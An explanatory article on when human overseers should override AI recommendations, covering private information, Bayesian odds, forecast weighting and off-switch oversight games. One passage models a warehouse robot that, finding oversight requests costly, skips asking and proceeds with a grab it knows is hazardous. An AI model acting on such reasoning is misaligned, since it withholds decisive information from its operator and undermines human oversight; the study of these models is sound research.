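# When human overseers should override AI judgments using information the AI lacks

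## Overrides, deference and private information

Many organisations now have an AI system make a prediction or recommend an action, and leave the decision to a person who can accept the output or overrule it. Hospitals and courts work this way, as do companies that pay people to check what language models write. The person and the system often draw on much the same records, but the person sometimes has information the system lacks. People have long asked whether that extra information is reason enough to overrule a system that is, on average, the better judge. Sociologists were already comparing psychiatrists' parole predictions with a scoring formula in the 1920s.

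Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case from an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada, that has most of the elements of the override problem. An elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for giving intravenous fluids quickly after such a flag, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, the nurse at the bedside, to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, so it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and told Hart to go ahead anyway. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed the treatment.

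An *override* is a final human decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. The physician's order was an override if the alert and its protocol count as the recommendation. To *defer* is to adopt the other party's judgment as final, as the charge nurse wanted to do. *Shared information* is evidence that both the overseer and the AI use. *Private information* is anything with predictive value that the overseer has and the AI does not use.

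By that definition, information can be private even when the AI has access to it, as long as the AI doesn't use it. The woman's electronic record may well have mentioned kidney failure, but if neither the alert nor the protocol took account of it, Hart's knowledge of it was still private information. The requirement of predictive value also rules out much of what people notice, since a vivid detail may have no bearing on the outcome. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models miss "a bunch of really important stuff", such as how patients walk and how they answer questions. Because language models can now process the free text of a health record, an observation that only the nurse knew may stop being private once somebody types it into the chart.

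The law often requires that someone be able to override an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This duty does not yet apply. Under an amending regulation that the EU adopted in July 2026, it will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 does not specify when an overseer should use this power.

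### Four reasons for disagreeing with an AI

People disagree with an AI for at least four reasons. The disagreements look the same from the outside, but only some of the reasons justify an override.

Private information is the most promising reason for an override. Hart had seen a catheter, which bore directly on what the fluids would do. A fact like that can justify an override if it outweighs the evidence behind the AI's output, and one can calculate how strong it has to be.

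Two parties can also read the same evidence differently. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a review in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the example of a radiologist who sees nothing worrying in a mammogram on which an AI has marked a possible tumour. Both judgments rest on the same image, so at most one is right, and the radiologist's confidence is weak evidence about which. An override makes sense here if the radiologist has a record of reading this kind of image better than the AI does, which is possible but shouldn't be assumed. In one study of lung cancer diagnosis that the review cites, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI about 80%.

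Overrides can also come from noise. A loan officer who reads the same application twice, a week apart, may approve it once and reject it once, though nothing about the applicant has changed. If the AI gave the same answer both times, the officer disagreed with it once only because of noise. Noise never justifies an override, even when the override turns out well by luck. The officer can't feel the difference between noise and a sound disagreement, because a random shift towards rejection comes with reasons, like any other judgment.

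Noise can also hide good private information. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, studied how to elicit that information. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units from past data, and a shop manager knows of a street festival that should add about 20. If we ask the manager for a full forecast, they have to redo the algorithm's work in their head. They get a number between 90 and 110, add the festival, and say 128. We can't tell how much of the extra 28 comes from the festival and how much from bad arithmetic. If we ask only how far the algorithm should adjust its number for things it does not use, the manager says 20. Ibrahim and colleagues proved, in simple models, that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and their experiments with students and online workers supported this. The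 advantage disappears if the forecaster is perfectly consistent. It also shrinks as the estimate of the festival's effect gets noisier, because asking for the adjustment does not reduce that noise.

The remaining reason is a difference in goals. An algorithm may estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, while the judge also cares what detention would do to the defendant's children. A judge who releases the defendant on that ground need not dispute the estimate. Such an override can be entirely proper, whereas it is improper for a recruiter to pass over the top-ranked applicant in favour of someone from their own college. Measures of predictive accuracy can't distinguish the two, because the difference is whether the overseer is entitled to pursue the goal. The Henderson case also partly involves a difference in goals. The alert concerned whether the woman had sepsis, which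 the catheter did not rule out, but Hart's objection was about whether the standard treatment would harm her.

### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared clinicians' judgment with simple statistical formulas. An actuarial table puts the chance that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90%. This Friday Glotz has a broken leg, and anyone who knows this will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero. The table doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have counted them.

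Meehl accepted that a rare, decisive fact like this justifies departing from the formula, but worried about facts that merely resemble one. A broken leg is easy to verify and clearly keeps people from going to the cinema. Most of the things that tempt people away from a formula are less certain (Glotz looked tired, Glotz was rude about the director), and people who are allowed to make exceptions tend to find too many. Meehl's remedy was to record how often the clinician's guesses turn out to be right. However the clinician arrives at a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially," as Meehl's book puts it in a passage quoted in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025).

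Some invented numbers show why the score matters. Over 1,000 Fridays, a rule that always predicts "goes" is right 900 times. Suppose one of the 100 misses is the broken leg, and a friend of Glotz catches it. The friend also overrides the rule on 20 other Fridays, on hunches with no predictive value. The rule would have been right on about 18 of those, so the friend is right on about two. In total, the friend is right on about 3 of 21 overrides. The friend will probably remember the broken leg better than the mistaken overrides, but accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88.5%.

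In about a century of comparisons, formulas have mostly predicted as well as clinicians or better. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors, and his scores predicted parole violations about as well as two prison psychiatrists did, or better. Recht summarises two later reviews. The first, from 2000, covered 136 predictions. The formula was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinician was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. The second, from 2006, covered 48 predictions. It favoured statistics in 52% of them and clinicians in 10%, and found the two comparable in the rest.

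Meehl compared the predictions of a clinician and a formula that have the same data, for outcomes that fit a short list. The record is therefore evidence about who makes better use of shared information. It is strong evidence against an override by the radiologist who is looking at the same image as the AI, and much weaker evidence against one by the nurse who has seen a catheter the AI doesn't know about.

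Recht objects instead that the way predictions are compared determines which method wins. If everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, and the future resembles the past, the method that best fits past averages wins more or less by definition. That seems correct, and it explains why the results are so lopsided. But a hospital deciding whether its staff should be free to override an alert is choosing a policy for thousands of patients, so it is reasonable for it to care about averages. Single cases are also very hard to judge on their merits. Hart believed that the fluids could have endangered the woman's life, and the reasoning is persuasive, but nobody observed what would have happened if she had received them.

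### The more-than-half test

In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects an error or creates one. If the two possible errors are equally harmful, overrides help overall only when more than half of them are right. If a reviewer makes *n* overrides and a share *q* of them are right, the number of correct decisions changes by *n*(2*q* − 1). With 200 overrides, of which 110 are right, the gain is 20 correct decisions. If one error is more harmful than the other, the required share changes. A doctor who treats patients that the software has cleared can be wrong most of the time and still do good, if the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly.

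A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results by overriding selectively. Suppose that, across 1,000 cases, the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, is right 70% of the time. They disagree on 300 cases, of which the AI gets 200 right and the reviewer 100. If the reviewer overrides every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 70%. But if the reviewer overrides only in the 60 disagreements where they have information the AI does not use, and is right in 45 of them, the overrides fix 45 errors and introduce 15, raising accuracy to 83%.

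A reviewer who is more accurate than the AI overall can also lower accuracy by overriding it. Suppose the reviewer is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, and they disagree on 150 cases, of which the reviewer gets 100 right. If the reviewer overrides only the 40 cases they feel most strongly about, and strong feelings turn out to be a poor guide, 15 of the overrides may be right and 25 wrong. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 79%. The result depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the cases they override, which can be very different from their accuracy on all cases.

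For the same reason, overrides have to be judged against how the AI performs alone. In-Mind describes a common pattern in which people do better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the AI would have done unaided. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after the software arrived would see an improvement and could easily miss that overrides were replacing correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Counting right and wrong overrides also requires knowing the outcomes, and in some settings they can't all be observed. In bail decisions, for example, a court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have turned up for trial.

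### Scoring probabilities

Many AI systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, and a person may adjust it slightly without reversing the AI's judgment. Evaluating these adjustments requires finer measures than counting right answers. One example can illustrate the three most common measures. Suppose 100 patients are identical in every respect that a formula uses, and 30 of them will develop a complication. The formula gives each patient a 30% chance of developing it.

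*Squared error* is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 for a patient who develops the complication and 0.09 for one who does not, and the average over the 100 patients is 0.21. Lower scores are better, and because of the squaring, a confident mistake raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

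A clinician now adjusts the forecasts, raising them to 50% for half of the patients and lowering them to 10% for the other half. If the choice of whom to raise is random, about 15 patients in each half will develop the complication, and the average squared error rises to 0.25. If the clinician has noticed something real, 25 patients in the raised half and 5 in the lowered half might develop it, and the same adjustments would reduce the error to 0.17.

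*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The clinician who noticed something real is calibrated, since the complication develops in half of the patients given a 50% risk and a tenth of those given a 10% risk. The noisy clinician is not calibrated. The formula is calibrated even though it gives all these patients the same probability, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of how much a forecaster knows.

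The *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures how well a score tells patients apart. It is the probability that a random patient who develops the complication gets a higher score than a random patient who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Within this group, the formula and the noisy clinician both have an AUC of 0.5, while the clinician who noticed something real has an AUC of about 0.74. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every probability would ruin the calibration without changing the AUC.

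The patients in the example are alike in all the data the formula uses, and the formula estimates their average risk correctly. No better analysis of that data could have distinguished between them, so whatever the successful clinician noticed was private information.

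## How strong private evidence must be to justify an override

Suppose the clinician who successfully sorted those 100 patients did so by checking for one sign, such as swollen ankles. Of the 30 patients who developed the complication, 25 had swollen ankles (83%), as did 25 of the 70 who stayed well (36%). The sign was about 2.3 times as common in the first group. This number is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

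### The odds rule

Likelihood ratios combine most easily with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 30% risk has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. An overseer with private evidence should multiply:

new odds = the AI's odds × likelihood ratio of the private evidence

For a patient with swollen ankles, 0.43 × 2.33 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. For a patient without swelling, the ratio is (5/30)/(45/70), or about 0.26, and the rule gives 10%. The two halves of the group developed the complication at these same rates.

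This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the right answer on two conditions. First, the AI's probability has to be accurate given the information it used. If 20% of patients with a score of 10% develop the complication, the overseer should start from 20%. Second, the likelihood ratio has to come from comparing cases in which the AI had the same information. The 100 patients met that condition because they were identical in everything the formula used, but real patients rarely are.

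A new probability justifies an override only if it changes which action is best. Treating a patient who would have stayed well does some harm, and so does failing to treat one who needed it. Call these costs *F*, for a false alarm, and *M*, for a miss. If the probability of the complication is *p*, treatment is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

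The right-hand side is the action threshold. If three misses do as much harm as seven false alarms, the threshold is 3/(3 + 7), or 30%. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, which gives the more-than-half test.

Dividing the odds at the threshold by the AI's odds gives the strength of evidence that an override needs. With a threshold of 30%:

| AI's estimate | Action it implies | Evidence needed to override |
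|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do not treat | 21 times as likely if the complication is coming |
| 10% | Do not treat | 3.9 times as likely if the complication is coming |
| 25% | Do not treat | 1.3 times as likely if the complication is coming |
| 60% | Treat | 3.5 times as likely if the patient will stay well |
| 90% | Treat | 21 times as likely if the patient will stay well |

The same observation can justify overriding the AI for one patient but not for another, depending on the AI's risk estimate. Swollen ankles, with a likelihood ratio of 2.3, would justify treating a patient whose risk the AI puts at 25%, since the risk rises to about 44%, but not a patient at 10%, whose risk rises only to about 21%.

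Overseers rarely know a likelihood ratio precisely, but a rough idea is often enough. Suppose a nurse thinks a sign is between two and ten times as common in patients who develop the complication as in those who don't. That range settles two of the three low-risk cases in the table. The nurse can override the 25% estimate, because a ratio of 2 is enough to justify it, but should not override the 2% estimate, which would take a ratio above 10. The nurse needs a more precise ratio only for the 10% estimate.

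The rule also quantifies Meehl's worry about facts that only resemble a broken leg. The table gives Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1. To predict that Glotz will stay home, the friend needs evidence that is at least nine times as common on Fridays when Glotz stays home as on Fridays when Glotz goes out. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. If looking tired is twice as common on Fridays when Glotz stays home, seeing that Glotz looks tired lowers the chance of going from 90% to 82%, so the friend should still predict that Glotz will go.

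To justify an override, private evidence of a rare event must be much stronger than people intuitively expect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not, so the flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. Even so, a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. Ignoring how rare the event was to begin with is the *base-rate fallacy*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* includes among the mistakes people can make when they assess evidence at trial.

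### Double counting

Breathlessness might be six times as common in patients who develop a complication as in those who do not. The AI puts a patient's risk at 10%, and a nurse sees that the patient is breathless. Multiplying the odds by 6 gives a risk of 40%, well above the 30% threshold, so the nurse overrides the AI.

But the AI has already used the patient's blood oxygen reading, and breathless patients tend to have low oxygen, so the 10% includes part of what the nurse noticed. We can measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because independent likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. If half the weight of breathlessness comes through the oxygen reading, the other half corresponds to a likelihood ratio of √6, or about 2.4. The correct risk is then about 21%, and the override is a mistake.

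The ratio of 6 was accurate for patients in general, but the nurse needed the ratio among patients with the same oxygen reading and the same values for the AI's other inputs. For a patient at 10%, an observation worth 6 no longer justifies an override if the AI's inputs already contain more than about a quarter of its weight.

This mistake is hard for the nurse to notice. Seeing a patient struggle for breath does not feel like rereading a number in the chart, and a risk score alone does not show which inputs produced it. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people only how far to adjust an algorithm's number for things it does not use. This method helps with noise but less with overlap, because the nurse still has to judge how much the breathlessness adds to the information the AI already has.

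Shared context can also make private evidence stronger. Two drugs may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. If the AI has already accounted for a patient taking the first, and a nurse learns that the patient also takes the second, the nurse's information has a likelihood ratio near 1 for patients in general but a very high one for this patient. Discounting every observation by a standard amount would therefore be wrong too.

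### Answers outside the range of the two opinions

The correct probability can lie outside the range between an overseer's estimate and an AI's, so a compromise may not be the cautious choice. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the overseer and the AI each have an independent signal that would alone raise its probability to 70%. Each signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by about 5.4, which raises the probability to 84%. Averaging the two estimates gives only 70% because it doesn't count the second signal as additional evidence.

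In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) make the same point about forecasters who each arrive at 0.9 from different evidence. The combined forecast should be above 0.9, but the average and the median both stay there. They also prove that if two forecasts are calibrated and sometimes differ, any weighted average that uses both is uncalibrated and lies too close to the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall. Averaging is good at cancelling noise, but it doesn't fully combine the forecasters' different evidence.

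The correction moves the estimate away from the base rate, even if the nearer of 0 and 1 is in the other direction. In Satopää and Ungar's example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should be higher than 30%. If two forecasters with independent evidence each say 30%, the odds rule gives about 42%. If it rained on 30% of days, the same two forecasts would add no information, and the combined forecast would stay at 30%.

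An overseer who compares only verdicts can miss an override that is justified only when the evidence is combined. Suppose a complication affects 10% of patients. The AI estimates one patient's risk at 20% from blood tests, and a clinician estimates it at 25% from a bedside examination. Both estimates are below the 30% threshold, so the AI and the clinician would each leave the patient alone, and the overseer sees no disagreement. But if the two findings are independent, combining them gives a risk of about 43%, which justifies an override. The rare disease in Amin and colleagues' example works the same way. One flag put the probability of disease at 6.5%, but if the AI is as accurate as the doctor and its errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

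All of this depends on the clinician and the AI having independent evidence. If the clinician's 25% came from reading the same blood tests as the AI, the two opinions would be two readings of the same evidence, and the best estimate would probably be in the low twenties. An overseer therefore has to know how the AI's evidence relates to their own to tell whether agreement should make them more confident.

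### Database experts and analyst experts

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), by the philosopher Ned Hall, distinguishes two kinds of expert. A *database expert* deserves deference because they have more information than you do, and an *analyst expert* because they are better at working out what given evidence supports. An AI may be either, both or neither, and an overseer who has extra evidence should treat the two kinds differently.

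Deferring to a database expert means adopting their probability as it stands, which makes sense while the expert has all the information you have. Hart, the nurse in Henderson, could have deferred to the sepsis alert in this way if everything Hart knew about the patient had come from the same readings. Once Hart saw the catheter, this no longer made sense, because Hart had information that the alert wasn't based on.

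Deferring to an analyst expert means adopting the probability the expert would reach if they had your extra evidence too. Elga (2007) illustrates this in *Reflection and Disagreement* with a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability the forecaster would give on hearing about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom you treat this way a "guru", and one whose stated probability you simply adopt an "expert". If the adviser's probabilities are *P′* and your extra information is *X*, treating the adviser as an expert about a claim *H* means adopting *P′*(*H*), and treating them as a guru means adopting *P′*(*H* | *X*), the adviser's probability for *H* given *X*.

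An overseer can give some AI systems the missing information and ask again. A doctor can do this with a language model by telling it about the catheter. A risk score with fixed inputs has no field for the catheter, so the overseer has to estimate the likelihood ratio. Under the odds rule, the AI then analyses the shared information and the overseer judges how much the new fact should change the odds. A nurse can be better than the AI at judging what the catheter means even if the AI is better at analysing the chart.

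Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, since even a forecaster with excellent data may be too drunk to use it. If a sober forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, you should conclude that something has gone wrong with the forecaster. Similarly, a hospital's software can produce an output so implausible that a faulty sensor is the most likely explanation. An overseer can then discard the output without any private information about the patient.

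Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that many experts are not certain they deserve deference, and that the usual formulas for deference fail for them. Some formulas become inconsistent, and others let you "defer" to somebody you expect to be wrong. On their alternative, you defer to an expert if you would rather let the expert's opinions settle your choices than settle them yourself. An overseer can apply that test to an AI whose accuracy is uncertain, without an exact theory of how the AI works.

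Elga also deals with disagreements over shared information. You and an equally good judge watch a horse race and see different winners. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement alone would give you some evidence that you were the better judge. Elga rightly finds that absurd. For the same reason, the radiologist in the mammogram example needs a track record to justify an override.

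### What happens when people ignore the overlap

People who don't account for the evidence they share with an AI can make worse decisions with its help than without it. Amin and colleagues worked out when this happens. In their model, a person is estimating a quantity about which there are many small, independent cues. The person and the AI each see some of the cues and average them. The precision of each average (the inverse of its error variance) is proportional to the number of cues in it. The person then combines the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, but treats them as independent even though some cues went into both. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

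Write τ₀ for the precision of what anyone would believe without any cues, τ_H for that of the human's cues and τ_A for that of the AI's. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The expected squared errors are:

- human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- human with AI: 1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. Amin and colleagues name four outcomes. *Augmentation* means that the AI's advice improves the human's decisions, and *impairment* means that it makes them worse. *Automation* means that the AI does best alone. *Complementarity* means that the human and the AI together do better than either alone, which requires augmentation but is a stronger condition.

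The formulas give the following errors when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the human already has 60% of the AI's cues:

| AI's precision | Share of the human's cues that are private | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Impairment |
| 0.8 | 52% | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | Complementarity |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | Automation |

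The weak AI in the first row does slight harm because the human already has most of its information and counts it twice. In the second row, the AI adds enough new cues to outweigh the double counting. In the third row, the AI is so well informed that the human's contribution is mostly repetition, and the human would do better to adopt the AI's estimate unchanged. With these numbers, combining the human's and the AI's estimates works best when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.2.

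If the human has less than half of the AI's cues, even a very weak AI helps. With τ₀ and τ_H still at 1, an overlap above 75% rules out complementarity, and the best policy switches directly from using the human alone to using the AI alone when the AI becomes more precise than the human.

Automation does better in this model only because people misuse the AI's advice. Someone who combined the AI's estimate with their own cues and corrected perfectly for the overlap would always outperform the AI alone. But in the third row, so few of their cues are private that their error would be 0.397, against the AI's 0.400. Because the correction is difficult, an organisation might reasonably decide not to pursue such a small gain.

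Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. They assume that the overlap is stable within each field, which holds as long as the AI draws its additional cues from the same pool. A new sensor could change the overlap, and so could a nurse who stops rereading the chart and spends the time examining patients. No one has measured λ in a hospital for this model, and Amin and colleagues leave that to future work. The model also covers only one of the mistakes people make when using private evidence.

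### Private knowledge of goals

The odds rule also covers overrides based on a difference in goals. In these cases, the overseer's knowledge of people's wishes changes the threshold but not the AI's probability. Suppose the AI estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 40% and recommends treatment because the usual threshold is 30%. The patient tells the doctor that the side effects would be as bad for them as the complication. Treating unnecessarily is now as bad as failing to treat when needed, so the threshold rises to 50%. The doctor should withhold the treatment, even without new evidence about the patient's risk.

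*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human's private knowledge of goals. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure how much the human would value an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it. If the human knows the action's value and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's choice gives the robot information about the goal that it could not get otherwise.

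Human error reduces the value of waiting for an overseer's decision. If an action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −3 with probability 0.2, always going ahead yields 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. A perfect overseer would block only the bad cases, raising the average to 0.8. An overseer who blocks 10% of the good cases and allows 10% of the bad ones would average 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66. If both error rates are *e*, the average is 0.8 − 1.4*e*, so letting the overseer block actions is better than always going ahead as long as *e* is below about 43%.

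An overseer can be wrong often and still improve results. Suppose that 80 of 100 actions are good and 20 are bad, and that a good action scores 1, a bad one scores -3, and a blocked one scores 0. Blocking an action then helps on average if the chance that it is bad exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. An overseer who errs 40% of the time blocks 32 good actions and 12 bad ones, so only 27% of the blocks are correct, but the average score still rises from 0.20 to 0.24. A gain that small matters only if review takes almost no time or effort. At a 10% error rate, the gain is 0.46 per action.

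People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more errors. If β is 1, this human wrongly blocks about 27% of actions worth +1 but wrongly allows fewer than 5% of those worth −3. The average result in the example is about 0.56, compared with 0.42 for an overseer who errs 27% of the time in both directions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

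The case for waiting weakens as the robot's uncertainty about the goal shrinks. If there is no uncertainty about the action's value, the human has no information to add, and any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's destination is already well established, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

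### When both sides have private information

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. Real overseers usually lack some of what the AI has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side its own partial view. In their main example, an AI helps somebody to delete files with a piece of code. The person knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI knows whether the code is the legacy kind, written for version 1.0, or the modern kind, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

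| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks permission, the person cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0, so they refuse, and +2 on version 2.0, so they agree. The average result is 1. This rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which the person again refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0. All of the gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth +3 and which the person would have refused. Results on version 2.0 stay the same because the person already agreed to everything there.

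Even a perfectly rational human should not always make the final decision. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. When each side knows something the other does not, simple rules of thumb fail. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make it optimal for the AI to ask the human less often. Both results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the human and the AI have the same goals.

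*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and private goals on the human's side. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, which the operator cannot see from the floor. For this operator, a safe grab is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the grab looks worth 49 on average and the operator would allow it. The threshold formula gives 430/(430 + 840), so the operator would stop the robot only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%.

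The robot can ask for oversight at a penalty of 100. If the operator does not treat the request as evidence, asking achieves nothing, so the robot avoids the penalty and makes the grab, even though it has detected the hazard and the operator would have wanted it to stop.

The pair can avoid this if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate to 100%, and the operator stops the grab. The robot assigns equal probability to working for this operator and working for one who would want the grab to proceed regardless. Even so, the arrangement gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal. Asking about a hazard is worthwhile whenever the chance of facing an operator who would stop the grab is above 100/840, or about 12%, regardless of how common hazards are.

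The robot's requests do not have to be perfectly reliable for this to work. Raising the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to just over 34% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the robot only needs to ask about 1.2 times as often before hazardous grabs as before safe ones. If it asked before every grab, the ratio would be 1, and the operator would be right to ignore the requests.

If the same robot and operator work together repeatedly, the operator may learn from accidents. In the example, a hazardous grab topples a stack or drops an item 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so a single accident proves that the grab was hazardous. Tong also considers an operator who takes a request into account only from the next round. The first request then carries a penalty of 100 and fails to stop the grab, but from the second round the operator stops the robot whenever it asks. Asking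 is better than never asking if the robot gives enough weight to later rounds and is likely enough to be working for an operator who would want to stop it.

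## Weighting two judgments by their reliability

The odds rule needs a likelihood ratio for the overseer's private evidence, and often nobody can supply one. But an organisation may have a record of how far off its AI and its staff have been, and can use it to decide how much each opinion should count. A party's *reliability weight* is the share of the combined judgment it gets based on its accuracy.

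The theory of these weights comes from economic forecasting. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) argued against the usual practice of picking the better of two forecasts of the same event and discarding the other, because the discarded forecast "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may draw on variables that the other forecast leaves out, which is private information in the sense used here. It may also assume a different relationship between the same variables, though Bates and Granger warned that combining does not always help in that case.

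### The best weight for two forecasts

Suppose an AI and a senior nurse each predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Both are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 day and the nurse's 1.5 days, so their average squared errors are 1 and 2.25. Their *error correlation*, which measures how strongly they tend to err in the same direction on the same patients, is 0.5.

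If the AI's weight is *w*, the combined forecast is *w* times the AI's forecast plus (1 − *w*) times the nurse's, and its error is the same weighted average of their two errors. Write σ_A and σ_H for the standard deviations of the AI's and the human's errors, ρ for the correlation, and *C* for the covariance, which is ρσ_Aσ_H. The expected squared error of the combination is

*w*²σ_A² + (1 − *w*)²σ_H² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*C*

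Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the AI's best weight:

*w*\* = (σ_H² − *C*)/*D*, where *D* = σ_A² + σ_H² − 2*C*

*D* is the variance of the difference between the two errors. That difference is the same as the difference between the two forecasts, so the hospital can estimate *D* before it knows any outcomes. At the best weight, as Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, sets out, the squared error is

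σ_A²σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/*D*

In the example, *C* is 0.75 and *D* is 1.75. The AI's best weight is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.857, and the nurse's is about 0.143. If the AI predicts 6 days and the nurse predicts 9.5, the best combined forecast is 6.5 days. Forecasts combined with these weights have a mean squared error of 0.964, compared with 1 for the AI alone and 1.19 for an equal average.

Even when weighted perfectly, the nurse's estimate therefore reduces the standard deviation of the error by less than half an hour. Weighting the two estimates equally raises it by about two hours, so a hospital that did this would have been better off ignoring the nurse's estimate.

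By the same formula, a weight that is off by *g* raises the squared error by *g*²*D*. The increase is the same whether the weight is too high or too low, so giving the nurse any weight up to twice the best one (about 29%) still beats using the AI alone, and any larger weight does worse. A hospital can easily overshoot because it has to estimate the weight from a limited record.

Ignoring the correlation between the nurse's and the AI's errors gives the nurse too much weight. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) shows that, for a person who receives advice, each party's best weight is proportional to the inverse of its squared error when errors are independent. That rule would give the nurse 31%. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined judgment's squared error would be 1.01, slightly worse than the AI's alone.

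### When the human deserves no weight

The nurse's best weight is (σ_A² − *C*)/*D*. This is positive only if *C* is smaller than σ_A², which means that

ρ < σ_A/σ_H

The human's judgment should therefore get no positive weight once the error correlation reaches the ratio of the AI's error to the human's. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the same boundary for any pair of unbiased forecasts. In the example, the boundary is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The table changes only the correlation, so the squared error of the AI's judgment on its own is always 1.

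| Error correlation | Nurse's best weight | Squared error at best weight | Squared error of equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
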